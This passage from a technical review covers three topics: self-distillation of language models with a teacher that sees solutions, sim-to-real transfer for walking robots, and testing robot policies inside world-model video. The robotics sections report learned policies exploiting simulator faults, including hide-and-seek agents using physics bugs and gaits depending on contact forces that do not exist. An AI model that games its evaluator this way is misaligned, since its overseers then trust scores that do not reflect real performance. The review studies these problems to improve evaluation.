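rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With λ = 0 the student copies the half-informed teacher, and with λ = 1 it copies the fully informed one. On MATH500, the score was 71.8% with λ = 1 and 74.6% with λ = 0.8, so a little less of the second half worked better.

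Another experiment gives reason to doubt that the student stores many answers. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, trained models for about 16 passes over questions that the models had got wrong in all 16 attempts. Qwen3 models have a *thinking mode*, in which they write long reasoning in a separate block before answering, but it was off here. After training, the models still got only 3% to 7% of their attempts right, although a model that had stored the answers could have given them. The sets of questions were small, though, so the training consisted of only about 6 to 30 updates. There is some evidence that students learn to write as if they had a solution, but much less that they remember the solutions.

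### Results that do not fit a simple story

One simple hypothesis is that the more the teacher's prompt reveals about the answer, the less the student learns to hesitate and the worse it reasons. Li, Xue and colleagues tested different kinds of information in the prompt on five models. The table gives the average change in mathematics scores, in percentage points.

| Teacher's extra information | Attempts of up to 256 tokens | Attempts of up to 1,024 tokens |
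|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| A different problem and its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Showing the teacher an unrelated solution, which reveals nothing about the answer, worked better than showing it the answer itself. With longer attempts, it worked about as well as showing the right solution. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B, students scored 41% to 42% when their teachers had wrong answers and 40% when they had correct ones, up from 34% before training. The gap between wrong and correct answers is too small to rank the methods. Robert and Qader point out that one question on a 30-problem test is worth more than three points, and that results can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds. Still, if the student had mainly been learning the answers, wrong ones should have done obvious harm.

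Responses also mostly became longer in these experiments, whereas in Kim and colleagues' they became shorter. The length limit on training attempts may be part of the reason. Li, Xue and colleagues stopped attempts after at most 1,024 tokens in these tests, while Kim and colleagues allowed 20,480. Hossain and colleagues found that more than 60% of attempts under the shorter limit ended before reaching an answer, so those attempts gave the student no practice in finishing.

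Part of what looks like learning from the solution comes from the teacher and student using different modes. Qiu and Agarwal got their largest gains when the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not. They then took away the teacher's solution and changed nothing else. After 100 steps, the 4B student scored 15.2 points higher and the 8B student 8.6 points higher than when the teacher had the solution. The difference for the 1.7B student was too small to be conclusive. The students were apparently learning to use habits from thinking mode in their direct answers, and the solution interfered with that.

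The solution did help the teacher itself. Of the problems that the 8B model had failed twelve times, the teacher solved 59% with the solution and none without it. When it continued an attempt that contained an error, the solution raised its success rate from 63% to 88.5%. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked teachers with the solution whether a partial attempt was correct so far, the teachers recognised only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. A teacher can use the solution to reach the right answer without identifying the student's mistake, so its feedback may not point to it.

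Findings also differ on which model sizes benefit. Hossain and colleagues found that standard self-distillation raised average scores by 3.05 points at 1.7B, 1.98 at 4B and 0.14 at 8B. Kim and colleagues found that AIME24 scores fell most in the smallest model, by a relative 46% at 1.7B compared with 12% at 8B.

The benefit to small models may also come more from the difference in mode than from the solution the teacher sees. Hossain and colleagues followed the original method, in which only the teacher uses thinking mode. At 1.7B parameters, the difference in mode accounted for 55% of the disagreement between teacher and student, and the content of the solution accounted for 30%. Kim and colleagues also tried the original method at that size, and scores rose at first and then fell. When both teacher and student used thinking mode, scores fell from the start.

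The kind of model also matters. Li, Xue and colleagues compared *instruction-tuned* models, which answer more directly, with versions trained to reason at length. All the teachers had the full solution. The changes are again in percentage points.

| Model | Attempts of up to 256 tokens | Attempts of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −2.7 | −4.7 |
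| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −5.1 | −9.6 |

Robert and Qader describe another study with the same pattern, in which reasoning models lost up to 17% of their score. This fits Kim and colleagues' explanation, since a model that relies on hesitating and checking has more to lose. But the pattern is not a firm rule, because in their own tests OLMo-3-7B-Instruct also ended below its starting score.

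### Two repairs

Hossain and colleagues changed which attempts the student learns from. They first cut the 1.7B student's attempts short at various points and let the model continue them with and without the solution. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached a correct answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage is therefore mostly in failed attempts, where it depends on information the student lacks. In standard training, about 70% of updates are on attempts that never reach a correct answer.

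Their method, OASIS, has the student write eight attempts at each problem and trains it only on the shortest correct one. In place of the solution, the teacher gets another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one. OASIS skips the problem if all eight attempts fail. The table gives the average gain in percentage points over the original model on three competition tests.

| Model | Standard self-distillation | OASIS |
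|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.05 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.98 | 3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 3.19 |

Most of these scores come from single training runs, and the difference at 1.7B is within the noise. When the standard method trained on more problems, OASIS's advantage shrank to 0.1 points at 4B and 1.0 at 8B. OASIS still needed only final answers, not written solutions, but it had to generate four times as many attempts.

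The results support the imitation-gap explanation, because the student does better when it copies the teacher only where it could have succeeded alone. They also suggest that the solution contributes little to the gains. On correct attempts, replacing the solution with a failed attempt, an unrelated solution or nothing moved only about 5% to 7% of the teacher's probability to other tokens. The student may be learning mostly the teacher's thinking mode from these attempts, as in Qiu and Agarwal's experiments. Selecting short, complete attempts could also help by itself.

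The other repair, Purified OPSD, still gives the teacher the solution but changes the target. It discounts the part of the teacher's preference that comes from the solution alone, and keeps the target close to what the original model predicts from the problem. The reason, Robert and Qader explain, is that a teacher with the solution favours tokens that the solution already implies and discourages words such as "wait" and "maybe", which it no longer needs.

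Qiu and Agarwal tested this repair in October 2026 with teacher and student both in thinking mode. Without the solution, the two would have made identical predictions, so any gain had to come from the solution. After 100 steps, Purified OPSD raised the average scores of the three Qwen3 models by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while the standard method lowered them by 1.9 to 3.6. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, they kept the loss the same and changed only the target. The model scored 55.8% before training, 58.5% with the purified target and 52.4% with the ordinary one, and it scored higher with the purified target in all three runs.

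This result supports Kim and colleagues' explanation more than the idea that the solution is useless. The solution contains something the student can learn, but copying the teacher directly also teaches the student confidence it has no grounds for. The support is indirect because higher scores do not measure whether the student hesitates and checks its work more often.

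## Walking robots trained in simulation

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error falls many times. Each fall can damage it, and someone has to set it upright afterwards. Engineers therefore usually train the policy in a physics simulator and then run it on the robot, which is called *sim-to-real transfer*. The simulator also scores the policy. Unlike a camera, it has the complete state of the simulated robot, but its physics are simplified, and a gait can depend on the simplifications.

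### What the simulator computes

A simulator advances the robot in steps of a few thousandths of a second. At each step it finds which surfaces are touching, calculates the forces between them and updates every position. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain the calculation in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*. Let q be the robot's position and joint angles, u the motor torques and f the contact forces. The simulator solves

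M q̈ + b = u + Jᵀf

for the acceleration q̈. Here M contains the masses, b covers gravity and the effects of existing motion, and Jᵀ converts contact forces into forces on the joints. Over a step of length Δt, the velocity changes by q̈Δt, and the position changes by the new velocity times Δt.

The policy's view comes from this calculated state. Unless engineers add errors and delays, the policy gets exact joint readings without delay, and in the simplest motor model it also gets whatever torque it requests. Real motors don't deliver torque this exactly. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list some of the reasons: battery voltage drops under load, gears have play, and motor electronics filter commands and limit the current.

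Before trying a policy on the robot, engineers typically look at a simulated score, such as the share of attempts without a fall, and a video of the simulated robot. The video can reveal a bizarre gait, but it is drawn from the same simulated state as the score. If the simulated motors respond faster than the real ones, the video just shows a robot with good balance. *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow for humanoid robots, adds a second simulator to measure how accurately the robot follows commands. On hardware, it demonstrates the policies without measuring this accuracy, because no motion-capture system was available.

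### A delay of four hundredths of a second

A simple balancing controller shows how much a short delay can matter. The robot measures its lean every 0.02 seconds and pushes back in proportion. Without a push, the lean grows by 10% per step, roughly as it would for a weight balanced 40 cm above a pivot. With a push of strength *k*,

next lean = 1.1 × current lean − k × measured lean.

A strong controller has k = 1.1 and a gentle one has k = 0.3. Without delay, the measured lean is the current lean, so the strong controller removes the lean in one step, while the gentle one leaves 80% of it. If the sensors and motors together take 0.04 seconds, the measured lean is two steps old. The table shows how both controllers respond after a nudge tilts the robot by 1°.

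| Controller | Delay | Lean after 0.1 s | After 0.2 s | After 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | none | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Strong | 0.04 s | −2.4° | 6.2° | 35.7° |
| Gentle | none | 0.33° | 0.11° | 0.01° |
| Gentle | 0.04 s | 0.52° | −0.23° | 0.04° |

With the delay, the strong controller keeps pushing against a lean that has already gone, and each swing is larger than the last. In a simulator without delay, it is the steadier controller by any measure, so training by reward would favour it.

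### Errors where the foot meets the floor

Contact forces are harder to simulate than delays. In the ideal rule for hard surfaces, a foot cannot sink into the floor, and the floor can only push on the foot, never pull it, and only while the two are touching. Friction is at most a fixed multiple μ of the force pressing the surfaces together. Satisfying all these conditions at many contacts at once is difficult, so many simulators solve an easier approximate problem. Beker and colleagues show that the approximation can make sliding objects lift off the surface and resting objects creep.

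*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the size of one such error. In this family of simulators, which includes the widely used MuJoCo, the floor can push on a sliding object across a gap of about the time step × the friction coefficient × the sliding speed. With a time step of 0.005 seconds, a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a foot sliding at 1 m/s, the gap is 4 mm. A policy could learn to use support from a floor that its foot does not touch, and someone watching the video would be unlikely to notice the gap.

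According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), early physics engines such as Bullet and PhysX were developed mainly for animation and games, and favored visually plausible motion over accurate contact.

Learners can find such faults on their own. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, with boxes, ramps and walls to move around. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls of the hiders' shelters. The hiders then learned that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, it passed through the wall and disappeared. The seekers also learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The researchers had wanted inventive strategies, but not ones that depended on faults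 in the physics.

### From evolved gaits to measured motors

The difference between a simulator and the real world is called the *reality gap*. It was a central problem in evolutionary robotics, where researchers improve a robot's controller by repeatedly varying the best candidates and keeping those that score well. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured it on a small four-legged robot in *Crossing the Reality Gap*. Two numbers set the robot's gait, and each gait was scored by the distance the robot covered in 10 seconds. Over ten runs, the gaits that scored best in simulation averaged 1,294 mm there but only 411 mm on the robot, where the distance varied greatly between runs.

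They then mapped the possible gaits with 5,500 tests in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. One region of high simulated scores contained gaits that hardly worked on the robot, but gaits in another region covered more than 900 mm both in the simulator and on the robot. The problem was therefore to find the gaits for which the simulator was good enough.

The *transferability approach* of Mouret and colleagues uses a few tests on the robot to train a second model, which predicts how closely a gait's real movement will match the simulated one. The prediction is based on the simulated distance, the body's average height and its final heading. The search then looks for gaits that do well on both simulated distance and predicted match. With about ten tests on the robot, this found gaits that performed similarly in simulation and on the robot. They went further on the robot than those from any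 other method tried, although their simulated scores were not the highest possible. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where a simulator fails can be easier than building a better one. For instance, simulated robots often jump unrealistically when they hit the ground, and a simple limit on body height would detect this.

Later work with neural network policies improved the simulator instead. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for Minitaur, a four-legged robot, in the Bullet simulator. The policy learned a slow walk in the standard simulator, but the real robot fell over immediately. One cause was Bullet's motor model, which chooses each force so that the joint's angle and speed meet a target at the end of the time step. A real motor controller can use only the present angle and speed, so strong corrections that are stable in Bullet can make a real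 leg oscillate.

The other cause was delay, as in the balancing example. Tan and colleagues sent a brief pulse to a motor and measured how long the sensors took to report the movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the board that controls the motors and usually 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that runs the policy. After they added both delays and a realistic motor model to the simulation, a gallop emerged in training. The gallop reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot.

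To see which changes mattered, the researchers trained 100 trotting policies under each of several conditions, then ran the three with the highest simulated returns three times each on the robot. Policies trained in the standard simulator did well in simulation but badly on the robot, even when training had included random pushes. Policies trained in the improved simulator with random pushes had similar returns in simulation and on the robot. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay made the policies fail on the robot.

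Giving the policy the motor angles as well as the body's tilt raised its return in simulation but lowered it on the robot. Tan and colleagues think that with more inputs, the robot's readings were less likely to resemble those from training.

Minitaur has simple motors that a formula can describe. The larger robot ANYmal has springs in its joints, and Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) spent more than a week tuning a formula for its motors without much success. They report in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* that policies could not take a single step on the robot without falling, whether they were trained with that formula or with ideal motors.

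A small neural network replaced the formula. It predicts the torque at a joint from the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, both measured now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds. The network was trained on less than four minutes of measurements. On data kept out of training, its average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for the ideal motor model. A policy trained with this network walked for five minutes under joystick control without failing. Another policy, trained for speed, reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot.

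### The same gait on screen and on the ground

Motor models have improved since then, but errors in simulating contact still matter. In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to cross rough terrain using a depth camera. Training favours gaits that take little effort, so the policies tended to take short steps and place the robot's feet on the nearest edge. A foot that is only partly on a stair usually holds in the simulator but often slips on a real stair.

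The fix was to penalize the policy during training for putting any part of the foot close to a sharp edge. Zhu and colleagues tested policies trained with and without this penalty on 1,000 simulated robots, and on the physical robot in 10 trials per terrain. "Foot supported" is the average share of the foot resting on the terrain in simulation.

| Terrain | Edge penalty | Foot supported | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
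|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | no | 68% | 100% | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs up | yes | 77% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | no | 50% | 99.82% | 6 of 10 |
| Stairs down | yes | 67% | 99.95% | 10 of 10 |
| Deep gap | no | 21% | 99.94% | 3 of 10 |
| Deep gap | yes | 84% | 100% | 8 of 10 |

The policies had almost the same success rates in simulation. On the physical robot, they succeeded in 17 of 30 trials without the penalty and 28 of 30 with it. Crossing the gap gives the cleanest comparison, because for stairs the physical robot used specialised policies, while the simulated figures come from a general one.

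The simulator could calculate how much of the foot was supported, which could have served as a warning, but the success rate did not include this measure. Zhu and colleagues steered the policy away from places where the simulated contact physics was wrong, rather than making the physics more accurate. The transferability approach also steers the policy away from such places, but Zhu and colleagues had to know about them beforehand.

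Other policies transfer with little loss. In *HuGo* (2026), language models write the code that makes a G1 robot's high-level decisions, and a separate learned policy moves the joints. For each of two tasks, the three programs with the highest simulated success rates had 15 trials each on the robot. The best program for one task succeeded in 14 trials and the best for the other in 10, close to their simulated rates. Some of the other programs succeeded less often than in simulation, mainly because the joint-level policy followed commands less accurately on the robot and contact behaved differently.

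Choosing policies by their simulated scores may contribute to such losses, because the highest-scoring ones tend to benefit from the simulator's errors. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) proposes ranking finished policies by an estimate of their worst-case performance instead.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared matched attempts in simulation and on hardware, though with a tabletop arm rather than a walking robot. In 57 pairs, the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only on the real arm. One policy put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts and 3 of 9 real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. Comparisons between policies carried over from simulation to hardware better than success rates did.

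*LocoManiLab* (2026) also found the same overall ranking of three humanoid policies in simulation and on hardware, although two swapped places on one task. This result is weaker evidence about transfer because each policy was trained separately for the two settings.

### Randomising the simulator

The most common fix is *domain randomisation*, which randomly changes the simulator's parameters for each training attempt. Tan and colleagues varied the robot's mass from 80% to 120% of its measured value, the delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds and the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25, among other things. A policy that works across all these versions of the simulator is more likely to work on the real robot. It may also learn to estimate the current version from the robot's recent movements, much as student policies infer the information given to their teachers.

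A policy may score well in simulation even if it needs training with randomisation to work on a real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained and tested without randomisation stayed upright in simulation about as often as one trained with it. Vibrations made the physical bicycle fall at once when it ran policies trained without randomisation.

The method assumes that the real robot resembles one of the random versions. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the parameters to *p* has the same effect on the robot's motion as adding a joint torque τ(s; p) that depends on the state *s*. The real robot's deviation from the simulator can also be written as an extra torque. Randomisation covers this deviation only if some *p* produces the same torque in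 every state.

There may be no such *p*, because the simulator may have no parameter for, say, the uneven pull of a motor's magnets or the way a gear's response depends on its earlier motion. Cha and colleagues therefore generate the extra torque with a small neural network whose weights they pick at random for each attempt. This covers a wider variety of errors without anyone having to name them, and it worked better than existing methods on a 100 kg humanoid. Somebody still has to choose a limit on the size of the torques.

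Wider randomisation can reduce performance. In the balancing example, if training draws a delay of either 0 or 0.04 seconds, the strong controller topples in half of the attempts, so training selects the gentle one. If the real robot has no delay, it then recovers more slowly than it could have. When Tan and colleagues varied the simulator's parameters, policies trained with randomisation had more consistent returns than those trained without it, but lower returns on average. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

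### Fitting the simulator and training on the robot

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, adjusted a simulator until its joint readings and actions had the same overall distribution as those of a real four-legged robot. They did not have to match the two moment by moment, so they needed no motion-capture cameras. The adjustment used less than five minutes of data from the robot, which then drifted off course much less, even when walking on two legs.

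A fitted simulator is only reliable for movements like those in the data. Hwangbo and colleagues trained their motor network on simple stepping motions. When they tested it on recordings of the finished policies, its average error rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres, still far below the ideal motor model's 5.74. Fitting also depends on the robot staying roughly the same. But their policies kept working for more than three months, during which the robot became about 2 kg heavier and received a joint with a spring three times stiffer. They had randomised masses and joint positions in training, which may have helped.

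Larger changes can fall outside both the measurements and the random variations. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two-legged robots with a load of up to 80% of their own weight and on an oil-covered floor. Their method adapts a learned model of the robot's motion to the new conditions and trains the policy with that model.

The most direct fix is to continue training on the robot. This removes the simulator's errors from the new experience, but the starting policy must already be good enough to avoid damaging the robot, and the reward must be measurable there. A simulated reward may use exact collision data that no real sensor provides. A short search on the robot also cannot easily turn a gait that depends on false contact forces into a different gait. When Mouret and colleagues improved their simulated gaits with ten steps of local search on the robot,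 the gaits covered more ground than before, but still much less than those from the transferability approach.

### How much a high simulated score proves

Thousands of randomised simulations are a demanding test of a policy, but they are not independent evidence about the real robot. They all use the same contact calculation, so an error in it affects them all. Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 robots using the same assumption, which let a foot rest on an edge, and simulating a million would have given the same misleading result.

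The range of variations also has to include the real conditions. The gentle balancing controller succeeds with delays up to 0.08 seconds, but at 0.1 seconds its swings grow too.

The definition of success can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that pushes a part into a socket. The simulator may count the attempt as a success because the part reached the right depth, even though it would fall out of a real socket. Improving the simulator's physics will not correct this score unless someone also checks the definition against real outcomes.

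Hardware trials avoid these problems but are usually few. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports falls in 2.1% of 1,024 simulated attempts and shows the same policy walking on a real G1 in one continuous run. Even ten successes in ten trials leave the success rate quite uncertain, since a robot that succeeds only 74% of the time would succeed in all ten about once in every 20 sets of trials.

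## Robot policies tested inside generated video

A *world model* is a neural network, usually adapted from a video generator, that has learned from recordings how a scene changes when a robot moves. It can start from a photograph, whereas a physics simulator needs a description of every object in the scene, including its shape, weight and friction. Engineers can test a policy in the video a world model generates, without using the robot. Such tests often rank policies in the right order, but the video may show the robot picking up a cup that it would have missed in reality.

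### How the test works

1. The policy receives a photograph of the starting scene, the robot's position and an instruction.
2. It chooses a short sequence of actions.
3. The world model generates the video frames that should follow from those actions.
4. The policy receives the last of these frames as its next observation, together with an updated robot position, and chooses more actions.
5. After many rounds, a person or a vision model watches the video and decides whether the task succeeded.

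This is a closed-loop test. Some studies use a simpler test called *replay*, in which they first run the policy on a robot or in a physics simulator, then give the world model all the recorded actions. The policy never sees the generated frames, so flaws in them cannot change what it does. The recorded actions may also hint at the outcome, since a policy that misses an object often goes back for it.

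A generated video doesn't come with the list of object positions that a physics simulator keeps, so the overseer has to judge the policy from the picture alone.

### Why failures turn into successes

Most world models for robots learn from demonstrations that people recorded to train policies. Yin, Mei and colleagues point out in *PlayWorld* (2026) that these recordings mostly show successful attempts. When the gripper closes and rises, the object nearly always rises too. A world model trained on these recordings can therefore show an object rising with the gripper even after a missed grasp. Li, Li and colleagues set out to correct this error in *DreamTrue* (2026).

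Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof that such data do not force a model to pay attention to the actions. Suppose the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation *x*. Let f(x, a) be a predictor of success that uses both the situation and the action *a*. Now define a second predictor,

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which ignores whatever action it is given. The two predictors agree on every recording, so they fit the data equally well. They differ only when somebody asks about an action that is not in the data, and a test of a new policy does exactly that. A real network may still do better than h, because it can learn from similar situations.

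The ambiguity disappears if the data contain two actions from the same situation, one that succeeds and one that fails. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best such prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per recording. A predictor that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero.

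Results with existing world models fit this explanation. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared videos generated by six such models with 100 ordinary recordings and 100 recordings of failed attempts. All six did worse on the failures by most measures. The two sets of recordings came from different sources, so some of the gap may be due to differences in the scenes rather than to the failures themselves.

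Yin and colleagues changed the training data instead. They let a robot play with objects for up to eight hours at a time while a vision-language model suggested things to try. They then compared a world model trained on six hours of play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. The model trained on play generated video that differed less from real recordings of missed grasps (an error of 0.066, versus 0.080), but the two models were almost the same on successful attempts (0.082 versus 0.084).

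### Measuring and repairing the error

Xu and colleagues measured how well world models distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail. They took a successful demonstration, kept its actions up to a chosen moment and changed the later ones, for example by opening the gripper too early or tilting the wrist. Some changed attempts still succeed, so they ran the changed actions in a simulator or on a robot to check the outcome.

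One of the models, Cosmos Policy, generates images and rates the likelihood of success from 0 to 1. The researchers counted how often it rated failing actions above 0.5. Their fix, CureWM, trains the model further on the original data and on changed attempts, of which 242 failed and 580 succeeded. The table shows results on 484 other failures and 1,196 other successes in LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks.

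| Model | Failures rated above 0.5 | Successes rated 0.5 or below | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 79% | 31% | 0.50 |
| Further training on the original data | 80% | 31% | 0.50 |
| CureWM | 30% | 38% | 0.74 |

The released model's ratings were no better than guessing. The repair made them informative but also increased false alarms. Three further models trained with CureWM rated 38% to 43% of the failures above 0.5, so the 30% in the table is the best of four results.

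A model that invents few successes may still be poor, because it may rate nearly everything as a failure. The released model did this on a set of longer tasks, where it rated only 2.5% of failures above 0.5 but also rated almost all successes at 0.5 or below. The repair did not help.

The kind of failure in the training data also matters. In a matched comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 changed demonstrations that had failed and another on 140 failures from a policy's own attempts. The first model rated successes 0.124 higher than failures on average, and the second only 0.014 higher. The changed demonstrations share their opening actions with a success, as in the proof, but the two sets also differed in their types of failure.

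For a physical robot arm moving a cup, the researchers used a different world model, Ctrl-World, and checked whether the end of each generated video looked more like images of the real success or the real failure. After training on successful demonstrations alone, the model generated a success-like ending for 27 of 30 failing action sequences, compared with 10 of 30 with CureWM. A repair made with the cup did not clearly carry over to picking up a cube.

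### Missing the point where a policy breaks down

A world model can get a policy's overall success rate roughly right and still be wrong about when the policy fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, illustrate this with a robot that puts cloth in a basket. When someone moves the basket, the robot's real success rate collapses, but its success rate in the generated video stays high. An engineer who relied on the video would wrongly conclude that the robot can cope with a moved basket.

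They give no measurements for the basket, but they measured the same kind of error against physics simulators. They changed the position, angle or size of one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. In the RoboTwin simulator, they found 60 pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They measured both settings in each pair again with new runs, then used seven world models to test the same policy in those settings.

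In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Of the seven world models, four predicted a rise in success, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

Across all pairs, the world models underestimated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. Choosing pairs with large changes makes this more likely, because a noisy estimate usually falls short of a very large change. But when Zhang and colleagues reran the simulator, it reproduced the changes to within two points on average. The world models also often got the direction of the change wrong. Even the best model for each kind of change was right only 59% to 76% of the time.

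The videos also misrepresented how policies failed. In a task where the robot arranges blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing a block in 16%. In video from the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on the video would have worked on placing, although grasping was the larger problem in the simulator.

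World models can also underestimate a policy's success rate. In a LIBERO task, changing a book's angle from 40 to 50 degrees reduced the real success rate from 100% to 70%, but three of the six world models tested predicted 0% at both angles. One possible reason is that the policy in a closed-loop test acts on generated images, and flaws in those images may make it fail when it would otherwise succeed.

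### How a high correlation can hide failures

Other studies report close agreement between generated video and reality. Tu and colleagues trained a world model, HF-WM, on videos of human hands and robots, with extra training on altered actions. They used it to evaluate six robot policies, each with 90 real attempts. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.98, and the average error was 2.4 percentage points, or about two attempts in 90. Yin and colleagues also report a strong correlation with real performance.

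A correlation measures how close the points on a graph come to a straight line. It does not require the line to be the right one. Suppose a world model shows every real success correctly but turns one failure in five into a success. A policy with a real success rate *s* then has a success rate in the video of

s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.8s.

| Policy | Real success rate | Success rate in the video |
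|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 28% |
| B | 30% | 44% |
| C | 50% | 60% |
| D | 90% | 92% |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is perfect, but policy A appears to succeed almost three times as often as it does, because it has the most failures that can be mistaken for successes.

Li and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in Ctrl-World, the baseline for their own model, DreamTrue. They took four policies, three two-armed tasks and two visual settings in RoboTwin, with ten attempts for each of the 24 combinations. The line that best fitted Ctrl-World's results was

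predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087.

On this line, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time appears to succeed about 13% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed about 91% of the time. The correlation was still 0.86.

DreamTrue learns from altered actions without anyone having to carry them out. It generates videos of what might follow, and a reward model trained on human labels penalises visible faults, such as an object that moves without being touched. The average error in success rates was 7.1 percentage points with DreamTrue, compared with 12.9 with Ctrl-World. The next table counts individual attempts.

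| World model | Failures shown as successes (of 144) | Successes shown as failures (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 | 13 |
| DreamTrue | 12 | 11 |

DreamTrue's overall success rate was only 0.4 points too high, partly because its two kinds of error almost cancelled out, but it still missed one in twelve failures.

These results look much better than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found correlations between −0.31 and 0.60 for success rates in RoboTwin. Random variation does not explain such low figures, because a second set of simulator runs had a correlation of 0.94 with the first. The tests differed in two important ways. HF-WM and DreamTrue replayed recorded actions, while Zhang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests. Zhang and colleagues also compared policies within each task and then averaged the correlations, whereas the HF-WM comparison pooled all 90 attempts first, so errors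 on different tasks could cancel out. But the closed-loop tests did not include HF-WM or DreamTrue, so these two may also be better models than the seven that were tested.

### Is the video wrong, or the judge?

A wrong verdict can come from either the video or its judge. If the real robot misses a cup but the video shows the cup in its gripper, even a perfect judge will call the attempt a success, and only a better world model can fix the error. If the video correctly shows the cup on the table but a vision model reports a success, the judge is at fault, as with the drawers in real and simulated images.

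The two errors can also cancel. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 50%, but it succeeds in 60% of the generated videos. If the judge misses one success in six, the measured rate is 50%, which matches the true rate even though the videos and the judge are both wrong. GPT-5 judged the HF-WM videos, so the average error of 2.4 points combines errors from both sources.

Testing the judge on recordings with known outcomes can separate its errors from the world model's. Zhang and colleagues used two vision-language models as judges, and a human expert settled disagreements. The final verdicts matched the simulators' own success tests on 99.8% of a sample of simulator recordings. Most of the errors in their study therefore probably came from the world models, although generated videos may be harder to judge than clean recordings.

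People can also judge the generated videos without knowing which model made them. Xu and colleagues tested this on 15 failing action sequences with the cup. Before the repair, most raters saw a success in 8 of the 15 videos, while automatic comparison with real images counted 13. After the repair, the raters' count fell to 0 and the automatic count to 6. Both methods showed that the repair had helped, but the automatic one overstated how many invented successes remained.

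In the same study, a repair improved Cosmos Policy's judgement more than its generated images, so someone watching the video would have seen much less improvement than someone reading the ratings. In one set of LIBERO tests, the share of failures that the model rated above 0.5 fell from 73% to 28%, while the share of its generated images that looked more like success fell only from 56% to 45%.

The reward model behind DreamTrue also works only from images. Li and colleagues warn that when something blocks the view, the model may reward an interaction that looks plausible but is physically wrong. The people who judged the simulated robot hand in 2017 had the same problem.

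### What the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for ranking policies by their average success over many tasks. A world model that has matched real results for a particular robot can help engineers decide which policies to try on hardware first. The HF-WM and DreamTrue results support this use, although both come from replayed actions. A new policy has no recorded actions to replay, so it needs a closed-loop test, where the results so far are weaker. Xu and colleagues did not test whether their repair improves rankings.

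Estimating a policy's absolute success rate requires comparison with real attempts. Ctrl-World's line relating predicted to real success rates converts a predicted 13% to 5%. This correction could be far off for a single policy, because individual results were scattered around the line and its slope and height may change with the task.

World models can also help to choose actions or train policies. Tu and colleagues had a policy propose four sequences of actions at each step and used generated video to pick one, which raised success in a simulator from 27.8% to 30.0%. Yin and colleagues trained policies inside their world model and report improvements of up to 65% in real success rates. Such training favours any action that the world model wrongly shows as a success, so engineers still need to test the trained policy on real robots, as Yin and colleagues did.

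Using generated video to find out why a policy fails is harder to justify, because the closed-loop videos often show the failure at the wrong stage. Engineers can use a generated failure to help decide what to test on the robot, but the absence of failures in the videos is weak evidence that a policy is reliable.

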